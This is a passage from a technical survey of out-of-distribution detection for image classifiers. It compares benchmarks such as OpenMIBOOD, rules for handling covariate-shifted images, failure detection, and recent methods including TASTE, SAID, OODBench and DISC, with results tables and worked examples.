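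Outlier Exposure had been almost perfect on small images, with an average AUROC of 98.6% on six datasets with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. With ImageNet, it helps a little on new classes when the extra training images come from Places, and otherwise mostly hurts. The researchers found that it works well when the extra images resemble the test images. A set of 300,000 random pictures closely resembles the usual small test sets, but finding a set that covers everything ImageNet lacks is much harder.

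The two tasks are less separate than the design suggests. SSB-easy contains some known objects, and if these scored like ordinary known objects, even a perfect detector would reach only about 73%. MSP gets 80%, so part of its score for "new classes" must come from giving those known objects low scores.

### Medical benchmarks that count a changed appearance as a warning

A hospital may want to know that its images come from an unfamiliar scanner even when the possible diagnoses are the same. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) therefore keep covariate-shifted in-distribution (csID) images separate from the original in-distribution images and measure how well detectors distinguish the two. They argue that pooling these images, as OpenOOD does, mixes a detector's performance with the classifier's ability to generalise. Their three benchmarks draw on 14 datasets.

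| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find dividing cells in tumour tissue | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain scans |
| csID | Other slide scanners | Smoke in the picture | Another scanner, another type of MRI |
| Near-OOD | Other tumours, some from dogs | Instruments from other operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
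| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | Heart and abdomen |

Under a strict definition, the CT scans would be csID, because they show the same patients as the MRI scans and the labels still apply. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to be reliable on them. The COVID benchmark of Yang, Zhou and Liu raised the same difficulty.

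They tested 24 post-hoc detectors. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, was far ahead of the rest.

| AUROC against ordinary known images | MIDOG, csID | MIDOG, near-OOD | PhaKIR, csID | PhaKIR, near-OOD | OASIS-3, csID | OASIS-3, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.2% | 91.8% | 65.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 62.7% | 72.4% | 81.1% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
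| KNN | 58.0% | 61.6% | 34.1% | 55.4% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| MSP | 53.4% | 55.9% | 32.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Energy | 54.5% | 56.9% | 32.0% | 40.2% | 33.9% | 49.4% |

On MIDOG, MDSEns detects a change of scanner more easily than a different kind of tumour. Its separation is almost perfect on one near-OOD set where the species, scanner and laboratory all differ from those of the training images, but much worse on another where all three are the same and the tumour is different. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore warn that its overall result is potentially misleading. They suggest that the early layers, which respond to edges and colours, pick up the change in appearance.

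MDSEns also has the advantage of using examples of both known and OOD images to set its layer weights. The researchers tuned detectors on images from the same near-OOD datasets that they used for testing, so the OOD images used to set these weights probably came from the test datasets.

MSP and energy are often no better than chance, and they give smoky pictures higher scores than clear ones. In the surgery benchmark, the classifier labels many unfamiliar robotic instruments "grasper". Its average confidence in that label is 94% on those images, compared with 79% on images from the training hospital. Feature-based detectors do better here, whereas logit-based ones tend to do better on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features form tighter groups.

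A high csID score is a success on this benchmark, whereas OpenOOD would treat it as a failure. ViM separates unfamiliar MRI scans from ordinary ones about as well as it separates scans showing strokes and tumours. It would help a hospital notice that a scan is unusual, but not determine whether the scanner or the disease is new. Gutbrod and colleagues accept this limitation because medical training data is scarce, and making a classifier reliable on every scanner may be harder than detecting the scans on which it might fail.

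## Whether a detector should accept shifted images that the classifier gets wrong

A hospital may want a warning about every scan from an unfamiliar scanner, whereas OpenOOD's full-spectrum test penalises a detector for rejecting a blurred beagle. Neither rule depends on whether the classifier labels the image correctly. Some researchers think a detector should be judged by whether it accepts the images the classifier labels correctly and rejects the ones it gets wrong, because a wrong label can do the same harm whether the image shows a blurred beagle or an animal from a new class.

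### Three rules for the same image

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, count every shifted image as OOD, whether it is a sketch of a known class or a photograph of a new one. They use a single yes-or-no variable for whether an image comes from the training distribution, because a model generally can't tell the two kinds of shift apart. For shifted images of known classes, they say they aim only to "reject a low confidence prediction", but their tests penalise a detector whenever it accepts a sketch. The best argument for this rule is that a classifier's measured accuracy only describes images like those in its test set, and its mistakes on other images often go unnoticed. However, the rule also makes the detector reject many images that the classifier gets right, since DINOv3, for example, classifies about 80% or more of ImageNet-C correctly.

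The full-spectrum setting instead accepts all of these images. Yang, Zhou and Liu defend this by arguing that a model should generalise beyond its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers design networks and data augmentation to keep predictions the same when an image's look changes, so using those predictions to detect such a change works against the design. The setting also has the advantage that every classifier gets the same test, because the right decision depends only on the image and the class list. But accepting an image is little use if the classifier mislabels it, and the ResNet-50's implied accuracy on OpenOOD's csID images is only about 35%.

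The failure-detection rule accepts only the images that the classifier labels correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that, for most applications, it is unrealistic to assume that only new classes cause errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the task out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) writes the rule as

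$$m_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x), \\ 1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq \Omega(x), \end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. An image of a new class always has $m_f = 1$, because none of the available labels is right. Even some training images have $m_f = 1$, since classifiers rarely get all of them right.

Averly and Chao proposed the same rule in 2023 under the name "model-specific OOD", according to Baek and colleagues, who recommend it for their photographs of ImageNet pictures. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that whether to reject an image then depends on the model. This makes networks harder to compare. A failure-detection score means little without the classifier's accuracy, since a network with 50% accuracy gets a perfect score if all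 its mistakes have low confidence, while one with 99% accuracy can score badly because of a few confident mistakes.

### One set of images under all three rules

Suppose a classifier of dog breeds receives ten blurred dogs and names four of them correctly. It also receives ten foxes, which were not in its training data. Three detectors each reject eight of the foxes but treat the dogs differently. The first rejects anything blurred. The second uses the classifier's confidence and accepts three of the correctly named dogs and one of the misnamed ones. The third responds only to class and accepts nine dogs, including all four correctly named ones. The table counts each detector's right decisions out of 20 under each rule for which blurred dogs it should accept.

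| Detector | Reject all | Accept all | Accept if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects anything blurred | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Follows confidence | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Responds only to class | 9 | 17 | 13 |

Each detector wins under one rule, although all three are equally good at rejecting foxes.

AUROC also depends on which blurred dogs the detector should accept. Suppose we add ten sharp dogs to the four correctly named blurred dogs, six misnamed blurred dogs and ten foxes. The classifier names all the sharp dogs correctly, and the confidence-based detector scores them above the other 20 images. Suppose also that the correctly named blurred dogs outscore the foxes in 36 of 40 pairs and the misnamed dogs in 21 of 24, and that the misnamed dogs outscore the foxes in 24 of 60. If the detector should reject all the blurred dogs as well as the foxes, it ranks every pair correctly and its AUROC is 100%.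 If it should accept all the blurred dogs, it ranks 160 of 200 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 80%. If it should accept only the correctly named ones, it ranks 217 of 224 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 97%.

### A gain that depends on rejecting sketches

Hsu and colleagues' detector, DeConf-C, shows the same effect with real images. They start from the rule of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)},$$

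where $d_{in}$ means that the image is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier reports only the left side. If an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution husky, the classifier is 90% confident in "husky". DeConf-C builds each logit as a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$, in the hope that training will make $h_i$ behave like the numerator and $g$ like the denominator. It then uses the largest $h_i$ as its score. Nothing in the training data forces this split, so whether it works is an empirical question.

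Hsu and colleagues tested it on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and held out the other 172 as new classes. The table shows AUROCs against photographs of the known classes.

| Images to reject | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
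| Known classes, sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| New classes, sketches | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Known classes, quick drawings | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| New classes, quick drawings | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

DeConf-C is nine points better than MSP at rejecting sketches of known classes, a gain that a full-spectrum test would count as a fault. It is five points worse than MSP at finding new classes in photographs. For quick drawings, whether the class is new makes almost no difference to detection. Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes alone are the hardest shift to detect.

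### Whether specialised detectors catch more errors than MSP

Baek and colleagues applied the accept-if-correct rule to an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. They used 1,000 photographs for each of 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings. The average MSP and ODIN scores rose with the classifier's accuracy across these combinations, as they should. The relationship was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the classifier got wrong.

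Averages over a whole setting can't show whether a detector picks out the classifier's mistakes within it. To measure this, Baek and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's selections that are right with the share of the relevant images it finds. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH. But on five sets of new classes, including SSB-hard and NINCO, ViM was the best of the five detectors. The ranking thus depends on the task, as it did for Yang and colleagues, who found that MSP beat eight other detectors at failure detection.

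MSP has an obvious advantage here, because a label is more likely to be wrong when the classifier splits its probability between several. Guérin and colleagues warn, based on their experiments on popular datasets, that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and that comparing detectors on OOD data doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. The same scoring formulas can often be used for both OOD detection and catching errors. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, the two tasks differ mainly in their objective and evaluation.

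But MSP can fail badly on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) tested detectors on such images using ImageNet and a ResNet-50. MSP had an AUROC of 25.4%, so it usually gave the attacked images higher scores than ordinary ones. Mahalanobis distance reached 67.9%, and SCOPED, which uses an image-generating model, reached 78.7%. These figures include any attacked images that the classifier still got right, but the attacks are designed to produce wrong labels, and the successful ones evidently did so with high confidence. So the evidence favours MSP for ordinary errors and unusual camera settings, but not for deliberate attacks.

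### Why someone may want only the new classes

A failure detector rejects misclassified images of known classes, such as beagles, along with images of new classes, such as foxes. This is fine if a person will check every rejected image or the system will stop, but it is a poor way to collect data for new categories. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 1,000 photographs of known species, of which the classifier gets 24% wrong, and ten of an unknown species. A perfect failure detector would reject 250 photographs, only 4% of which show the unknown species. A perfect new-class detector would reject only the ten photographs of the unknown species.

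The next step differs as well. To correct a misnamed beagle, a developer needs more training images of an existing class or a better lens, whereas recognizing a fox requires adding a new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that keep learning after deployment. Depending on the shift, such a system might denoise an image, discard it or retrain on it.

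A benchmark can serve both purposes by separating the csID images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, as Yang and colleagues did with ordinary photographs. Readers could then work out the score under either rule from the separate AUROCs and the classifier's accuracy.

### The claim that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues object to most current detectors, regardless of the benchmark. A detector of new classes should determine whether an image comes from outside the known classes. MSP and related scores instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and Mahalanobis distance and KNN measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Training a classifier only on the known classes does not ensure that either measurement indicates whether an image comes from outside them.

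Their simplest demonstrations use networks trained on very few classes. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. These results are convincing for such networks, but they are weaker evidence about a network with 1,000 classes, which has to learn many more features to tell its classes apart.

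For ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and new images, although a real detector has no new images to train on. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 95%. Other feature-based methods could still reduce the remaining error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible for any such method. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, whereas distance-based scores can draw curved ones, and a detector can also use earlier layers that contain information the last one has lost.

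Their other result on features is stronger. Keeping only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of new classes raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The features often contain the useful information, but choosing the right directions requires knowing what the new images will be.

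To examine uncertainty, Li and colleagues use ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes. A classifier is reasonably unsure which label to give a desk with a monitor on it, although both classes are known. Scores such as MSP separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, which is good evidence for their argument. Their evidence from the "striped" images in Textures is weaker. They found that networks were highly confident on these images and treat this as a failure to detect a new class. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found in their audit that the stripes often belong to a zebra, an ImageNet-1K class, so some of this confidence is probably justified.

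Across 14 networks and three new-class sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of new images on average at the usual threshold. On ImageNet-OOD, max-logit accepted 84.6% of new images with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2. These scores can help detect new classes even if they measure something else, but how much they help depends heavily on the network.

Li and colleagues extend their conclusion to the usual remedies, where it holds to different degrees:

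- **Combining features and logits.** Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The combination can't separate images that look alike to both scores, though it can still reduce errors that only one of them makes.
- **Training on outliers.** On CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most new-class sets, which hardly supports the claim that it fails. Their better objection is the cost, since it lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.
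- **Uncertainty about the network's parameters.** Researchers often measure this by comparing several trained networks. It shrinks as training data grows, even though new classes still exist, so it can't be the same thing as being OOD. But that argument concerns unlimited data and doesn't show that the method is useless with the data people have.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** This does pose the right question, but only for the examples in training. With keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", a network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. Two outlier classes are very few, so a broader collection might do better.
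- **Larger networks and more pretraining.** These generally helped, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, though part of the gain came from networks that had already trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues also reject generative models, which estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Detection requires comparing two probabilities, $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and such a model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. In their example, known data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data has an AUROC of only 85.5%, because it also flags values far below 0, where new data rarely fall. A model centred far to the left fits the known data badly but has an AUROC of 92.1%, the best possible.

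The example is correct, but the bad model does better only because the new data lie to the right. If half of them lay around −2 and half around 2, the accurate model would give the best possible ranking, so someone who doesn't know where new data will appear could reasonably prefer it. The difficulty is that nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, yet every detector must assume something about it. NegLabel makes its assumption explicit by listing names of other things. Its error on ImageNet-OOD is much lower when it is given the true names, which fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis.

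### Usage in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) put five neighbouring fields into one framework so that researchers could place their work in it, but papers from 2026 still use "OOD" in incompatible ways.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts csID images as OOD. Its method, SAID, converts activations from several layers of a classifier into short lists of active features, then compares these lists with the average for the predicted class. In a vision transformer, corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the last layer but were separable from them in earlier layers. Under the full-spectrum rule, a detector should accept corrupted images, so the overlap in the last layer is desirable and adding the earlier layers would probably make the detector worse.

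SAID also has the best average AUROC for new classes on a ResNet-50, at 89.6%, but that average includes MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of COVID images, which differ greatly from ImageNet's photographs. On OpenOOD's five sets, SAID averages 84.0%, slightly below max-logit's 84.3%.

*TASTE* has an aim closer to failure detection, which is to flag only shifts that affect the classifier. Let $f(x)$ be a classifier output, such as the probability of the predicted class, and $p(x)$ the density of the training images. The score is a sum over the pixels $x_i$:

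$$T(x) = \sum_i \left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Over the training distribution, the score averages zero. For a shifted distribution $q$, let $u = \nabla(\log q - \log p)$, which points towards images that the shift has made relatively more common. The average score is then

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[u \cdot \nabla f\right],$$

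where $\nabla f$ describes how the output changes with each pixel. The score therefore responds to a shift only in directions that change the output. Take $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$ and a two-dimensional bell curve. Moving the data ten units along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ leaves $f$ unchanged, and the average stays at zero. Moving them ten units along $(1, -1)$ changes $f$ as fast as possible, and the average becomes about 14. On handwritten digits, shifting the digit sideways affected neither accuracy nor the score, whereas rotating it affected both.

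Kozyra and Reinert want a detector to accept shifted images that the classifier gets right, but in their main benchmark they count all of CIFAR-10-C as OOD, including those images. TASTE's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C is 61.9%, compared with 61.2% for MSP and 62.6% for energy. Some of TASTE's shortfall from 100% may come from accepting images that the classifier gets right, as they intend.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term OOD for inputs to models that answer questions about images. These models learn from web data and have no fixed class list, so Lin and colleagues doubt that anyone can find classes that are truly new to the models. They call an object OOD if it is unimportant to the scene or has an unusual form, even if its category is common. They used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to pick out candidates from everyday photographs and street scenes, and people checked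 a sample. The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

On the 18,000 questions that both CLIP and BLIP-2 had flagged, accuracy was mostly 20% to 30% lower than on ordinary ones (26% lower for GPT-4o). This shows that such models miss inconspicuous objects. However, the selection favoured objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched poorly to their names, which partly explains the drop for similar models. A half-hidden cup in a kitchen may also be an ordinary sight, and calling it OOD comes close to using the term for anything difficult.

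Jaziri and colleagues would rather report the type of shift than a yes or no. Their method, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image and has a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, remove it. It compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel values, structure, texture and other measures, producing a long list of numbers instead of one score. A small network learns from labelled examples to identify the type of shift from these numbers.

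| | Names the type, CIFAR-10 | Names the type, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 37.6% | 20.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| Ten ordinary scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ten ordinary scores together do about as well as DISC, so the main problem there seems to be reducing everything to one number. On ImageNet, DISC does far better. The "types" are particular datasets or alterations, such as MNIST, ImageNet-C or mirrored CIFAR-10 images, and the network has seen labelled examples of each. It may therefore have learnt to recognise particular datasets rather than kinds of shift. Hardly anyone needs to detect mirrored images, either.

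Jaziri and colleagues also prove that a single score can't always separate different shifts. If different images share a score, a shift can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs, so the detector can't distinguish the two distributions. The same can happen with a list of scores whenever different images can share the same list, so DISC reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it.
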